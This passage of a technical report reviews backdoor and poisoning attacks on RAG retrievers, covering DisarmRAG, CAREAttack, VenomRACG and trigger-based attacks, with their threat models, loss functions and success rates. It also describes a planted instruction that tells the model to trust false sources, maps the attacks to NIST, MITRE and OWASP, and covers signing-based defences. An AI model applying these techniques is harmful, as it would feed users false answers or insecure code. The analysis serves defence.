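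Seeing the corpus matters most to attackers who can't add to it, because they have to find an existing document worth promoting. An attacker who can add a document knows what it contains, but if they can't see the competing documents, they don't know how high it has to score. They could aim for a very high score to be safe, but that would take a larger change to the model, which is probably more likely to disturb other rankings.

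The order of events can matter too. Dai and colleagues try to keep query vectors near their original positions and mainly move the vector of the planted instruction, so the operator must encode that instruction with the altered model. On the update route, if the attacker planted the instruction before the update, this may not happen until the operator next re-indexes.

### What four experiments assume

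The four attacks in the next table all give the attacker full control of the weights. They differ in almost everything else.

| | Dai and colleagues (DisarmRAG) | Liu and colleagues (CAREAttack) | Li and colleagues (VenomRACG) | Xu and colleagues (*Backdoor in the Loop*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the model gets into use | Model hub | Hub, update pipeline or the platform's own system | Model hub | Public repository or outside trainer |
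| Change the weights? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add documents? | Yes, and the attack needs it | Optional, since the target passage may already be there | Yes, and the attack needs it | No |
| See the corpus? | No | Not listed as a capability, but the attacker starts with the competing passages | Fully in one version, not at all in the other | Yes |
| Predict the queries? | Yes, the exact questions | Yes, the exact questions | Only a common word in them | Only the trigger |
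| Query or change the language model? | Neither, for the deployed model | Can't change it directly, querying not stated | Can query it but not change it | Can't inspect or change the deployed agent, but can practise on a reference agent |
| Alter the retriever later? | Yes, by uploading new versions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Liu and colleagues start their definition of the task with a list that pairs each target query with the passages to promote and the legitimate passages that compete with them. They don't say that the attacker can read the corpus. A shopping platform could make this list from its own catalogue, but a stranger who uploads a model to a hub would have to guess the competing passages or take them from a similar public collection.

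Li and colleagues test one attacker who can see the whole collection of code and another who knows nothing about it and prepares the attack with public datasets instead. The second attacker is much closer to the position of someone who uploads a model and waits for others to use it, and they report similar success rates for both.

None of the four lets the attacker change the deployed language model, which is realistic for outsiders. Dai and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't query it, which is cautious because anyone can query a company's public chatbot. They therefore develop their planted instruction by testing it on language models that the attacker can reach, against typical safety instructions.

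### Where the stories and the assumptions part

Dai and colleagues and Li and colleagues both motivate their attacks with a model on a public hub. Both attacks also require the attacker to get documents into the adopter's corpus, which uploading a model doesn't help with. Because the attacker doesn't know who the adopters are, the only practical way is to publish the documents somewhere public and hope that an adopter indexes them.

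This greatly reduces the number of likely victims. Suppose 1,000 organisations install the altered model, 5% of them index pages where the attacker can publish, and users ask the target question at 10% of those. The attack can then work at

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5

organisations. The figures are invented, and the conditions aren't really independent, since a model for a narrow field attracts adopters with similar documents and similar questions. But a download count alone would greatly overstate how many adopters are exposed to an attack that also needs a planted document.

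Li and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker can plant documents, because code-generation systems often collect samples from GitHub and Stack Overflow, where anyone can post. Xu and colleagues argue that planting documents can be difficult in practice, such as when an organisation indexes published scientific papers or official technical documentation. An attacker can download the same collection but can't change the organisation's copy. Each group is probably right about the kind of corpus it has in mind. The specialised variants that Dai and colleagues cite to show demand include bge-m3-es-legal-tmp-6, a model for Spanish legal text. A collection of statutes and judgments is much closer to Xu and colleagues' example, so DisarmRAG wouldn't work on it unless the adopter also indexed less controlled material.

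The attack by Xu and colleagues needs no planted documents, but it assumes that the attacker knows the corpus. Someone who uploads a model to a hub rarely does, unless the model is obviously meant for one famous collection. The assumption fits the other supplier they consider, an outside trainer, much better, because a contractor hired to tune a retriever for a company's manuals would expect to receive them.

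Long and colleagues present their attack as practical because it doesn't require access to the retriever's weights. But the attacker does have to contaminate the victim's training data and plant passages in the corpus. Someone inside an update pipeline is more likely to have access to both than a stranger is.

They also describe the share of planted passages, 0.048%, as minimal. In their corpus of about 21 million passages, that is roughly 10,000. For a company with 20,000 passages, the same rate would be about ten, but ten might not be enough there. An outsider controls how many documents they plant but usually doesn't know what percentage of the corpus those documents make up.

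The experiments of Liu and colleagues give the attacker fewer resources than a platform would have in their e-commerce scenario. A platform has search logs, can test each change on real traffic and can repeat the attack whenever the catalogue changes. The experiments use none of this and attack a fixed list of questions, so a determined platform could probably do better than their results suggest.

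### A hospital, a support assistant and a shop

Suppose a hospital's assistant answers doctors' questions from 400 clinical guidelines, and a committee approves every one. A stranger on a model hub can't add to this corpus, which rules out DisarmRAG and VenomRACG. The attack of Xu and colleagues remains possible, particularly if the hospital uses national guidelines that anyone can download. CAREAttack also remains possible if the target passage is already in the corpus.

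Even if every guideline is sound, retrieving the wrong one can do harm. The retriever might return adult dosages for a question about a child, or an old edition that nobody removed. A drug's name would make a good trigger for the attacker, since doctors type it themselves and general benchmarks rarely contain it. The hospital can limit the damage by deleting superseded guidelines and filtering by patient group before the retriever ranks anything. It can do both without detecting the poisoned model. But the retriever could still leave out the right guideline, and the language model may then answer from what it learned in training.

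A support assistant that indexes web pages may be much more exposed. It resembles the hospital if it indexes only pages the company writes, but if it also indexes a public forum, anyone with an account can add a document. If the assistant cites its sources, the attacker can then ask it a question to see whether the planted post has reached the index. Users' questions are often short and predictable, like the request for a support email address in Liu and colleagues' example.

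This system best fits DisarmRAG's assumptions, but the company still has to install the attacker's retriever. An attacker who can post on the forum might skip the retriever and rely on corpus poisoning, which is less work. The altered retriever is worth the extra work if the planted post doesn't rank highly enough on its own or the language model rejects its claims.

In an online shop whose sellers write their own listings, the operator has the strongest position of anyone in the three examples. It sees the catalogue and the searches, controls the retriever's weights, and doesn't need to plant a document. An ordinary seller can write listings but has no control over how the retriever ranks them.

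A seller could gain that control if the shop runs a third-party embedding model from a hub. Someone who publishes an altered model and also registers as a seller can write listings, browse most of the catalogue and run searches to check the results. They lack the search logs, but popular product searches are easy to guess. Of the hub attackers considered here, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements of the published attacks. They still have to persuade the shop to use their model, and a large platform that trains its own retriever wouldn't need it.

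### Entries in the NIST, MITRE and OWASP lists

Security teams often classify threats using a shared list so that organisations can compare them. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists model poisoning as a supply-chain attack, a category that covers the hub route and most forms of update tampering. That category doesn't naturally cover a platform that alters its own retriever, because no outside supplier is involved.

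ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, is more detailed. Several entries in the July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS (2026), match steps on the three routes:

| What the attacker does | ATLAS entry | Maturity label |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a model's weights | Poison AI Model | Demonstrated |
| Gets an altered model into someone's system | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model | Realized |
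| Builds a credible record for a publishing account | AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation | Demonstrated |
| Re-registers an abandoned publisher name | Masquerading | Realized |
| Uses a stolen access token | Valid Accounts | Realized |
| Wins users with a sound model, then releases a malicious update | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull | Realized |
| Contaminates training data | Training Data Poisoning | Realized |
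| Plants a passage in the corpus | RAG Poisoning | Demonstrated |

MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the labels. "Feasible" means a technique has worked only in research. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels apply to whole techniques, so they can mislead a reader interested only in retrievers. The entry for compromised models includes ordinary malware hidden in a model file, and one such incident would justify "Realized" even if nobody had ever poisoned a retriever. For the published retriever attacks alone, "Feasible" would be the natural label.

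The MITRE ATLAS entry for poisoned models also doesn't fit retrievers well. It describes changes to particular categories in predictive models and to topics, concepts or facts in generative ones, but an embedding model produces neither categories nor text. The RAG Poisoning entry covers malicious content in the indexed data, which is corpus poisoning. Someone who searches ATLAS for threats to a RAG system could find that entry and overlook the risk of poisoned retriever weights.

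Only Poison AI Model clearly fits the shopping platform. The supply-chain entries describe an adversary gaining access to a system, but the platform already owns its system.

In August 2026, the GenAI Security Project of OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, published *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, its current list of the ten main risks to language-model applications, with mappings to the NIST and MITRE frameworks. Three of the risks bear on retrievers. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* lists them as supply chain (fourth), data and model poisoning (fifth), and vector and embedding weaknesses (ninth).

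CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a security vendor's guide, summarizes each risk in one line. The supply-chain risk includes compromised models, so an altered retriever from a hub belongs there. Data and model poisoning involves manipulated training or embedding data, which fits Long and colleagues' attack better than a direct edit to finished weights. The summary of vector and embedding weaknesses covers poisoned documents and leaks between customers, but doesn't mention poisoned embedding models. OWASP's full entries may be broader than these summaries.

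A category in any of these lists identifies the kind of attack but leaves most of the six questions unanswered. NIST's taxonomy comes closest to covering them because it also classifies attacks by what the attacker can do and know, but its users still have to work out the answers for their own systems. A hospital's risk register would list both DisarmRAG and the attack of Xu and colleagues as a poisoned model that arrived through the supply chain. Yet if the hospital lets nobody else add documents, it is safe from DisarmRAG but exposed to the other attack.

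## What experiments with poisoned retrievers have found

A poisoned retriever must change the rankings for chosen inputs and keep them close to normal for all others. Researchers combine these two conditions into a single quantity, called a loss, and then adjust the retriever's weights to make it as small as possible.

### Two terms in one loss

In its general form, the loss is

total loss = L_target + λ · L_keep.

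L_target is large when the target passages rank too low for the chosen inputs. L_keep is large when the altered model treats ordinary queries differently from the original model. The number λ sets the weight of the second term.

In CAREAttack, Liu and colleagues build the first term by comparing scores. For a query q, a target passage t and an honest passage h, a simplified version is

max(0, m − s(q, t) + s(q, h)),

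where m is the lead the attacker wants the target to have. In the two-dimensional example, the honest passage started at 0.940 and the target at 0.906. If m is 0.05, the loss starts at 0.05 − 0.906 + 0.940 = 0.084. The five-degree turn swaps the two scores and cuts the loss to 0.016. After a turn of a little over six degrees it reaches zero, and this term then gives no reason to alter the model any further.

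The second term works against the first. In the example, the same five-degree turn narrowed the honest passage's lead on the second query from 0.166 to 0.100. The ranking didn't change, but a term that compares old and new scores would still penalize the shift.

Liu and colleagues found that this protection weakened the attack only slightly. Without it, their altered retriever put all five target passages in the top five for every one of 100 target queries. With it, an average of 4.93 target passages reached the top five. The disturbance to ordinary queries, measured as the change in the average number of correct passages in the top five, fell proportionally much more, from 0.0740 to 0.0024.

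Li and colleagues train the model on a mixture of ordinary and altered examples. The ordinary examples, rather than a separate second term, preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

Neither term involves the language model. Even when a retriever meets both conditions, the language model may disregard the passage it received and give the user the right answer. Experiments therefore need to measure answers as well as rankings.

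### Trained triggers and edited lists

In two of the four recent studies, Li et al. and Xu et al. train the retriever on many examples that contain a trigger, then test it on new questions. The other two, CAREAttack and DisarmRAG, edit the retriever's weights for a list of queries and count the attack as successful when those same queries return the target passages.

Editing can change much less of the model. CAREAttack alters 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and an edit for 300 target queries took about 44 minutes on one graphics card. Preparation for DisarmRAG took under six minutes for one query and more than four hours for 25. These times are too short to deter a determined attacker.

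Liu and colleagues report no test with reworded questions, so their results apply only when the user's text matches the attacker's list.

The earliest experiments, in three papers from 2024, trained retrievers to respond to triggers. Long and colleagues used grammatical errors as the trigger, and Liu and colleagues report that the retriever still performed normally on error-free queries. Clop and Teglia tampered with the fine-tuning to make a topic the trigger, and their planted document contained instructions for the language model. TrojanRAG, by Cheng and colleagues, linked several kinds of trigger to planted passages with false content. All three attacks required the attacker's own documents to be in the corpus.

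### What the planted passages do by themselves

Planted passages would have some effect even with an unaltered retriever. Experiments by Liu and colleagues make it possible to separate this effect from that of poisoning the retriever. They took 100 target queries from each of three public collections: Natural Questions (questions people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia), MS MARCO (Bing searches and web pages) and HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page). For each query they added five passages that support a false answer, so planted passages could fill all of the top five results.

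They then passed the top five to a language model and recorded how often it gave the false answer. These are the results for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as the retriever and Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, as the language model:

| | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passages in the top five, original retriever | 2.65 | 1.87 | 4.72 |
| Planted passages in the top five, altered retriever | 4.93 | 4.84 | 5.00 |
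| Gain from the altered weights | 2.28 | 2.97 | 0.28 |
| False answers, nothing planted | 3% | 3% | 7% |
| False answers, planted passages and original retriever | 73% | 47% | 94% |
| False answers, planted passages and altered retriever | 98% | 93% | 96% |

The gain on HotpotQA is small because the attack already succeeded on most questions with the original retriever, which returned an average of 4.72 of the five planted passages. Mistral gave the false answer to 94% of questions with the original weights and 96% with the altered ones. The HotpotQA results are therefore good evidence that corpus poisoning works, but they are nearly useless for judging the effect of altering the retriever.

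Altering the weights made the most difference on MS MARCO, where the original retriever returned fewer than two planted passages per query and the altered one roughly doubled the rate of false answers. The pattern was the same for LLaMA-7B, the other language model. Altering the retriever raised its rate of false answers by 49 percentage points on MS MARCO, 24 on Natural Questions and only 5 on HotpotQA.

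The second retriever, bge-m3, also started higher on HotpotQA, where its count rose from 4.87 to 4.99. The count rose from 3.18 to 4.90 on Natural Questions and from 2.41 to 4.89 on MS MARCO.

Liu and colleagues also compared their attack with PoisonedRAG, a well-known corpus-poisoning method. With Qwen3-Embedding, the better of PoisonedRAG's two versions placed an average of 4.29 passages in the top five on MS MARCO and 4.57 on Natural Questions. The altered retriever placed only 0.55 and 0.36 more. With bge-m3, the differences were 0.21 and 0.06.

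So once the attacker can write to the corpus, altering the weights adds little to the count, though it may still help the planted text look ordinary. In one example, the query was whether an IRA is the same as a 403(b), both types of US retirement account. The PoisonedRAG passages began with stray code and foreign characters, while CAREAttack promoted the same false claims in normal English. But the stray characters come from the PoisonedRAG version that uses the retriever's weights to optimise its text. The simpler version puts the user's question in front of the passage, according to Dai and colleagues, and it did about as well on Natural Questions.

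The retirement example also shows a weakness in how Liu and colleagues count false answers. They search the response for the attacker's preferred answer, which in this case was "yes". The language model misled the user by replying that an IRA is the same as a 403(b), but the search would miss this because the reply didn't contain the word "yes". The search could also wrongly count a response that mentions the false answer only to reject it.

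### One common word in a request for code

VenomRACG, published in December 2025, tests whether a poisoned retriever can make a coding assistant write insecure programs. Li and colleagues built a corpus of 22,176 Python snippets and planted ten vulnerable ones, about 0.05% of the total. They chose the common words "given", "file" and "get" as triggers. Together, these words appear in about 22% of the test requests. For each word, they trained a retriever to favour the planted code.

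They counted a retrieval as successful when at least one planted snippet reached the top five. They then gave ten retrieved snippets to GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 and had a language model judge whether the resulting program was vulnerable. When choosing which snippets to plant, the attacker could see the whole corpus in the known-corpus setting and used other public code in the unknown-corpus setting.

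| Word in the request | Top-5 success, known corpus | Top-5 success, unknown corpus | Vulnerable GPT-4o output, known corpus | Vulnerable GPT-4o output, unknown corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| given | 36.64% | 51.29% | 35.98% | 41.44% |
| file | 50.04% | 39.41% | 39.27% | 29.51% |
| get | 38.58% | 42.13% | 33.91% | 29.49% |
| Average | 41.8% | 44.3% | 36.4% | 33.5% |

The paper's headline figures, a top-5 success rate of 51.29% and vulnerable output in over 40% of targeted cases, are both near the top of the range. The introduction gives 51.29% for the known-corpus setting, but in the results it is the figure for the word "given" in the unknown-corpus setting. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded 40% only for the word "file" with a known corpus, at 42.21%.

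Surprisingly, an attacker who can't see the corpus did slightly better on average. Perhaps seeing it doesn't help much here. When Li and colleagues planted randomly chosen vulnerable snippets, 38.50% of requests still returned one in the top five, compared with 50.04% when they selected the snippets carefully. Top-5 success also varied with the marker placed in the code, from about 28% to 52% across three markers for each word.

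The retriever's training examples and the snippets in the unknown corpus came from different parts of the same public dataset, CodeSearchNet. A company's private code could differ much more from the training examples, and the attack might then work less well.

Language models write insecure code even without an attack, so the rate of vulnerable output under attack needs to be compared with that baseline. The baseline was 17.56% for GPT-4o and 7.56% for DeepSeek-R1, so the attack appears to double the rate for GPT-4o and multiply it by four or five for DeepSeek-R1. But the results for BadCode, an earlier attack that the paper uses for comparison, cast doubt on that interpretation.

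BadCode's planted snippets almost never reached the language model. For the word "get" with a known corpus, they appeared in the top ten results for 0.87% of requests. DeepSeek-R1 still produced vulnerable output 22.03% of the time, about 14 points more than without the attack. The planted code can account for less than one of those points. The rest must have another cause, such as different test requests, worse ordinary results from the altered retriever, or inconsistent judging.

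This makes BadCode a rough control. Across the three words, two settings and two language models, the share of vulnerable output was 4 to 21 percentage points higher with VenomRACG than with BadCode, and about 13 points higher on average. That average amounts to one extra vulnerable program in every eight targeted requests, which would still be a serious problem for a software company, though it is a much smaller effect than the headline suggests. DeepSeek-R1 also judged the output, so it assessed its own code in half the tests. Li and colleagues report that its verdicts agreed closely with human assessments.

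### Prompts that ask the model to check its sources

A language model can disregard the text a retriever returns, and Dai and colleagues tested whether ordinary instructions in the prompt make it more likely to do so. They ran five earlier corpus attacks against GPT-4o mini, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-R1, and varied the instructions. The retriever was an unaltered Contriever, an open embedding model, and the questions came from Natural Questions.

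They report that average attack success fell from 82.3% to 22.3% when the prompt asked the model to check its sources. The fifteen combinations of attack and language model in the paper's main table give somewhat different averages:

| What the prompt asks for | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| A short answer | 76.7% |
| Use of real-world knowledge | 43.1% |
| A careful check of the supplied passages | 39.2% |
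| Both the check and real-world knowledge | 26.7% |

The headline averages may include further results from the paper's appendix. Either way, adding a sentence or two to the prompt stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, with almost no effort from the operator. The comparison slightly overstates the effect of these instructions, because the prompt with the highest attack success also asked for a short answer, which Dai and colleagues found discourages checking. Some of the improvement therefore comes from dropping that request.

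This finding matters for CAREAttack because Liu and colleagues asked their language models for concise responses and don't report asking them to check sources. They got false-answer rates of up to 98% with small, old models and the kind of prompt that helps an attacker most. A stronger model with a better prompt would probably reject more of the same passages.

A language model can check a passage only against what it learned in training or against other retrieved passages. Natural Questions covers facts in Wikipedia, which the models have almost certainly learned. But a model that receives a false support email address has nothing to compare it with unless a correct passage is retrieved too. Organisations use retrieval mainly for facts that models have not learned, so the fall in attack success may be much smaller in their systems. Telling a model to rely on what it learned in training could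 also make it reject a correct document that is newer than its training data.

DisarmRAG is meant to defeat source checking, even where that checking works, by making the retriever return false passages together with a planted instruction to trust the sources. Dai and colleagues tested it with a strong source-checking prompt. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's claim and not the correct one, a stricter criterion than Liu and colleagues used.

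On Natural Questions with GPT-4o mini, DisarmRAG succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 48.33% for the best corpus attack under the same prompt. The difference was larger for two models that reason at length before answering. DisarmRAG reached 94.75% on DeepSeek-R1 and 93% on QwQ, while no corpus attack exceeded about 31%. More reasoning helped the models resist false passages, except when a false passage was combined with an instruction to trust it.

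The 94% success rate is near the top of the range. Across six language models, three question collections and two versions of Contriever, the attack succeeded 65% to 94.75% of the time. With a GTE model as the retriever, it succeeded 65% to 73% of the time on Natural Questions, depending on the language model. These rates are still high for an attack on language models told to check their sources.

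Each of these figures also comes from many altered retrievers, because Dai and colleagues edited a separate copy of the retriever for every question in the main test. When they edited a single copy for 25 questions, success on Natural Questions fell to 78%. The planted instruction still appeared in the top five for 96% of the questions, so most of the decline must have had a cause other than failed retrieval.

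The researchers also retested TrojanRAG in this setting. Its best version reached a 65% success rate by retrieving only the planted instruction. When they trained it to retrieve both the instruction and false passages, it returned the false passages but never the instruction, and success fell to about 42%. The retriever learns to associate false passages with a question more easily because they resemble it. An instruction about how to answer has nothing to do with, say, the date of a battle, so getting it into the top five results takes a more deliberate change to the model.

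### An existing page in every search

In all the experiments so far, including those on CAREAttack, someone adds documents to the corpus. These experiments don't show whether altered weights can do any harm when the attacker can't add documents. *Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026) tests this directly.

Xu and colleagues gave a search agent, a version of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, an unmodified copy of Wikipedia to search. The agent received three passages per search. The researchers trained the retriever to return Wikipedia's page on Pavia Cathedral whenever a question contained the word "author". They tested 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, inserting the trigger word into each.

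The agent kept changing its query, but the retriever still returned the cathedral page in every search round for between 99.8% and 100% of triggered questions. The page ranked first in more than 99.7% of all rounds.

To measure the answers, Xu and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer. Compared with the same altered retriever on questions without the trigger, F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points:

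| Questions and retriever | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger | Fall | Search rounds without trigger | Search rounds with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, E5 | 57.04 | 28.07 | 28.97 | 2.22 | 3.00 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 56.59 | 26.49 | 30.10 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 71.15 | 48.67 | 22.48 | 1.58 | 2.50 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 71.47 | 46.30 | 25.17 | 1.61 | 2.56 |

The agent usually searched about one more time, but this didn't correct the answer. The poisoning did less harm on TriviaQA, perhaps because its questions usually depend on a single fact that the language model may be able to supply without a search.

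The drop in F1 seems surprisingly large, since the useless page takes up only one of three places. The other two passages may also have become worse, because the training moved the vectors of all triggered queries towards an unrelated page. The irrelevant text may instead have led the agent to write bad queries. The published averages don't separate these explanations.

The test also doesn't show that the attacker can choose the answer. Xu and colleagues showed that they had almost complete control over where one page ranks and, separately, that answers got worse. But an attacker gains nothing from bringing up a page about a cathedral when the question is about a novelist. They didn't test whether an agent would repeat a claim from a promoted page that is relevant and plausible, which is closer to what most attackers would want to know.

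The second attack has no particular target. It pushes useful evidence out of the results and promotes irrelevant passages. With the trigger added, F1 fell by between 18.8 and 30.9 points. All three triggers worked on both retrievers and both sets of questions.

Inserting a trigger by hand is slightly artificial, so Xu and colleagues also ran this second attack on 90 unmodified questions that already contained "author", such as one that asks who wrote a particular book. F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower than with the original retriever. In the worst case, with E5 on HotpotQA, the number of exactly correct answers fell from 39 (43.33%) to 11 (12.22%). The researchers did not test the attack that promotes the cathedral page on these 90 questions, so the result for natural triggers may not apply to it.

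A third attack makes the agent search longer. At its strongest setting, triggered questions took 78% to 88% more rounds and 80% to 126% more time than untriggered ones, and F1 fell by 24 to 29 points. At the weakest setting, the number of rounds rose by only 16% to 25%, which an operator might easily attribute to harder questions.

### How much ordinary queries changed

All four groups report that ordinary performance stayed close to normal. Their measures differ too much to rank the attacks by side effects, and some side effects reported as small look larger on closer inspection.

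The loss of under 1% that Dai and colleagues report on BEIR is about right for Contriever edited for one question, although one of the four accuracy measures on Natural Questions fell by 1.13 points. The losses grow as the attacker adds questions:

| Target questions in one retriever | Attack success, Natural Questions | Largest accuracy loss, Natural Questions | Attack success, HotpotQA | Largest accuracy loss, HotpotQA |
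|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 1.13 points | 84% | 0.39 points |
| 5 | 90% | 1.36 points | 83% | 2.26 points |
| 10 | 84% | 1.44 points | 81% | 3.61 points |
| 20 | 82% | 3.42 points | 79% | 4.35 points |
| 25 | 78% | 3.61 points | 78% | 5.15 points |

An edited GTE retriever lost 2.3 to 3.5 points on Natural Questions, so the loss is not under 1% for every embedding model.

CAREAttack appears to handle 100 target queries with fewer side effects. With Qwen3-Embedding, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by 0.0024 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and by 0.0209 on MS MARCO. On MS MARCO, however, the original retriever returned only 0.35 correct passages per target query before anyone planted anything. If it returned about as many for ordinary queries, a change of 0.0209 would be about 6% of the correct passages, which is small but not negligible.

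The measure compares two averages, so it would also be zero if 50 of 1,000 ordinary queries lost their correct passage and 50 others gained one.

Liu and colleagues say their method, CAREAttack, balances attack success and side effects better than simpler alternatives, but their results for bge-m3 don't consistently support this. MEMIT, an older and more general editing method, changed the ordinary average by 0.0093 on MS MARCO and 0.0077 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.0170 and 0.0201 for CAREAttack. MEMIT placed slightly fewer target passages in the top five, by 0.09 and 0.03 respectively, so an attacker who cared most about staying unnoticed might prefer it. The paper includes no detector, and its only test resembling a defence was further training on harmless data, which left most of the effect in place.

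The three retrievers altered by VenomRACG scored higher than the original on requests without the trigger word. Li and colleagues measured the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct snippet, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25. The original retriever scored 0.614 and the altered ones 0.657 to 0.669. Li and colleagues suggest that the training made the retrievers better at distinguishing targeted requests from others. However, most of the retrievers altered by the two earlier attacks also beat the original, so the original's score may simply be low. An adopter who chose the model with the best score would have picked an altered one.

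In Xu and colleagues' study, the evidence-suppressing attack changed F1 on untriggered questions by no more than 1.92 points in either direction, while the page-promoting attack lowered it by up to 2.4. The page-promoting attack also had an effect that F1 doesn't measure. The altered retrievers returned Pavia Cathedral for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions to which nobody had added the trigger, whereas the original retrievers never returned it. A few of these questions may have already contained "author", as about 0.8% of TriviaQA questions do, but that can't account for all of them. Someone reading through the retrieved pages might well wonder why the cathedral kept appearing.

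### Shopping data and live systems

None of the four recent studies used shopping data. Liu and colleagues described an e-commerce scenario but tested only on Wikipedia passages and web pages. Dai and colleagues used the same three question collections, Xu and colleagues used Wikipedia, and Li and colleagues used Python code. The later papers' accounts of the three attacks from 2024 mention no shopping experiment.

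The researchers did not attack any live systems. Xu and colleagues state that their work involved no production systems, and Dai and colleagues describe a closed environment. Some of the language models were commercial services, but the researchers supplied the retriever, the corpus and the prompts. None of the studies followed an altered retriever through a real download, an adopter's own tests and months of use.

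In one respect, a platform's task looks easier than the ones in these experiments, because a product that already scores close to the top results should need a much smaller change. The own-brand blender in the earlier example needed to rise only from 0.77 to just above 0.79 to enter the top three, while Xu and colleagues moved a cathedral to the top of searches that had nothing to do with it.

A platform that wants to favour a whole brand has to affect thousands of different searches, without showing the brand's blenders to people looking for shoes. CAREAttack's largest edit covered 300 queries, in a test of running time, and DisarmRAG had already lost accuracy at 25. A trigger word can affect any number of searches, and a product word such as "blender" would be a natural choice. But when the trigger was "author", the target page came up in almost every search containing the word, however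 irrelevant the page was. A shop would want its blender to rank higher only when it roughly fits the request.

The experiments also use measures that don't suit a shopping assistant. Recommending the platform's own blender isn't a false answer, and there is no reference answer for calculating F1. A useful experiment would take a real or realistic catalogue, alter the retriever to favour one brand, and measure how often the assistant recommended that brand and how much worse the recommended products were. It would also need to keep the re-ranking step, which could undo or amplify a small change in the retriever's scores.

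## Checks before deployment and what each one can catch

Before deploying a retriever, an adopter can check who published it, whether anyone has changed it since, whether it runs code, and whether it ranks documents as it should. Good tools exist for the first three checks, but a poisoned retriever can pass them all, because poisoned weights can come from a known publisher, be unchanged since publication and contain no code. Only the ranking check tests for the effect the attacker wants, and it is the hardest to carry out.

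### Hashes and signatures

An adopter who records the hash of a tested model can later check that the file has not changed. Pinning a Hugging Face repository to a specific revision gives similar protection to the whole repository.

To check a new download, the adopter needs the correct hash from a source they trust, because an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the hash printed next to it. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* therefore separates checking a downloaded file's checksum, which NVIDIA's software for running models does automatically, from checking its signature, which lets customers confirm that NVIDIA published it.

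The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works like this:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the whole manifest with a private key and releases the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
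4. The adopter's software hashes the downloaded files, compares the results with the manifest and checks the signature against the publisher's identity.

NVIDIA points out that the signature covers configuration and tokenizer files as well as weights, all of which can affect a retriever's vectors.

The adopter also has to know whose signature to expect. OMS accepts keys that people create for themselves, so a stranger can put a valid signature on a poisoned model. Sigstore, one of the signing systems OMS supports, lets publishers sign through an online login instead of managing a key. The command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the adopter to specify the publisher's identity and the login provider. Sigstore also keeps a public log of signatures, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains, so a publisher can look for signatures made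 in its name without permission.

Someone who steals a publisher's Hugging Face token can upload an altered model but can't sign it without also having the signing key or login. A signature check would therefore catch the altered model, even though the upload looks genuine in the repository's history. It wouldn't catch tampering with the training data before the publisher signed the model, or a malicious model that the publisher signed.

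Signing software doesn't run the model or check its rankings, so it can produce a valid signature for an altered retriever just as it can for the original. A signature lets an adopter extend their trust in a publisher to a particular file. This is valuable if the publisher is careful and honest, but it adds very little if the adopter knows nothing about the publisher.

### Which hubs use signatures

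NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also reports that OMS has been built into NGC and Kaggle. Google (2025) planned to add signing to the upload process on model hubs, so publishers wouldn't have to remember an extra step.

Hugging Face isn't one of the two hubs that OpenSSF names, and it isn't clear whether it has adopted the standard since. Publishers can still publish signed models there, because the signature is an ordinary file they can upload next to the weights. But the adopter has to look for the file and verify it without the hub's help.

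A missing signature is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The signing software is also new. Version 1.0 came out in April 2025, and the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labels it "alpha". Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide for organisations that make or use models, describes maturity levels for adopting signing in stages.

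### Build records

A signature doesn't show how the publisher made the model. *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a GitHub post by the developer ralphbean, lists two other records that can. An SLSA provenance record describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials lists its components, including datasets and the base model.

For a variant of bge-m3, a full set of records would list the official commit the publisher started from, the training data, the code and the hash of the finished model. An adopter might then notice an unexpected dataset, or a training step in what the publisher called a plain conversion. Google hopes machine-readable records will automate much of the work after a compromise. If someone found a poisoned dataset, for example, they could use the records to find every model trained on it.

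A dishonest publisher can write a false record of how a model was trained. A record that the build system produces and signs automatically is harder to fake, unless the attacker controls the build system. Even an accurate record may not reveal the poisoning if it lists a dataset that nobody knows is poisoned. Repeating the training seldom shows whether the record is true, since two training runs rarely produce identical weights even when nobody has tampered with them.

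### Code in the checkpoint

Loading weights from safetensors files, refusing custom Python code and scanning for malware all protect the adopter's machine, but a clean scan is no evidence that the retriever's rankings haven't been manipulated.

### Comparing rankings with a trusted model

The adopter can check for altered rankings by comparing the new model's results with those of a model it already trusts. The trusted model is the official checkpoint for a variant from a hub, or the version already in service for an update. The adopter encodes the corpus separately with each model, because vectors from different models can't be compared, and runs the same queries through both, preferably real ones from its own users.

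For each query q, the top-k overlap is

|Rₖ(q) ∩ R′ₖ(q)| / k,

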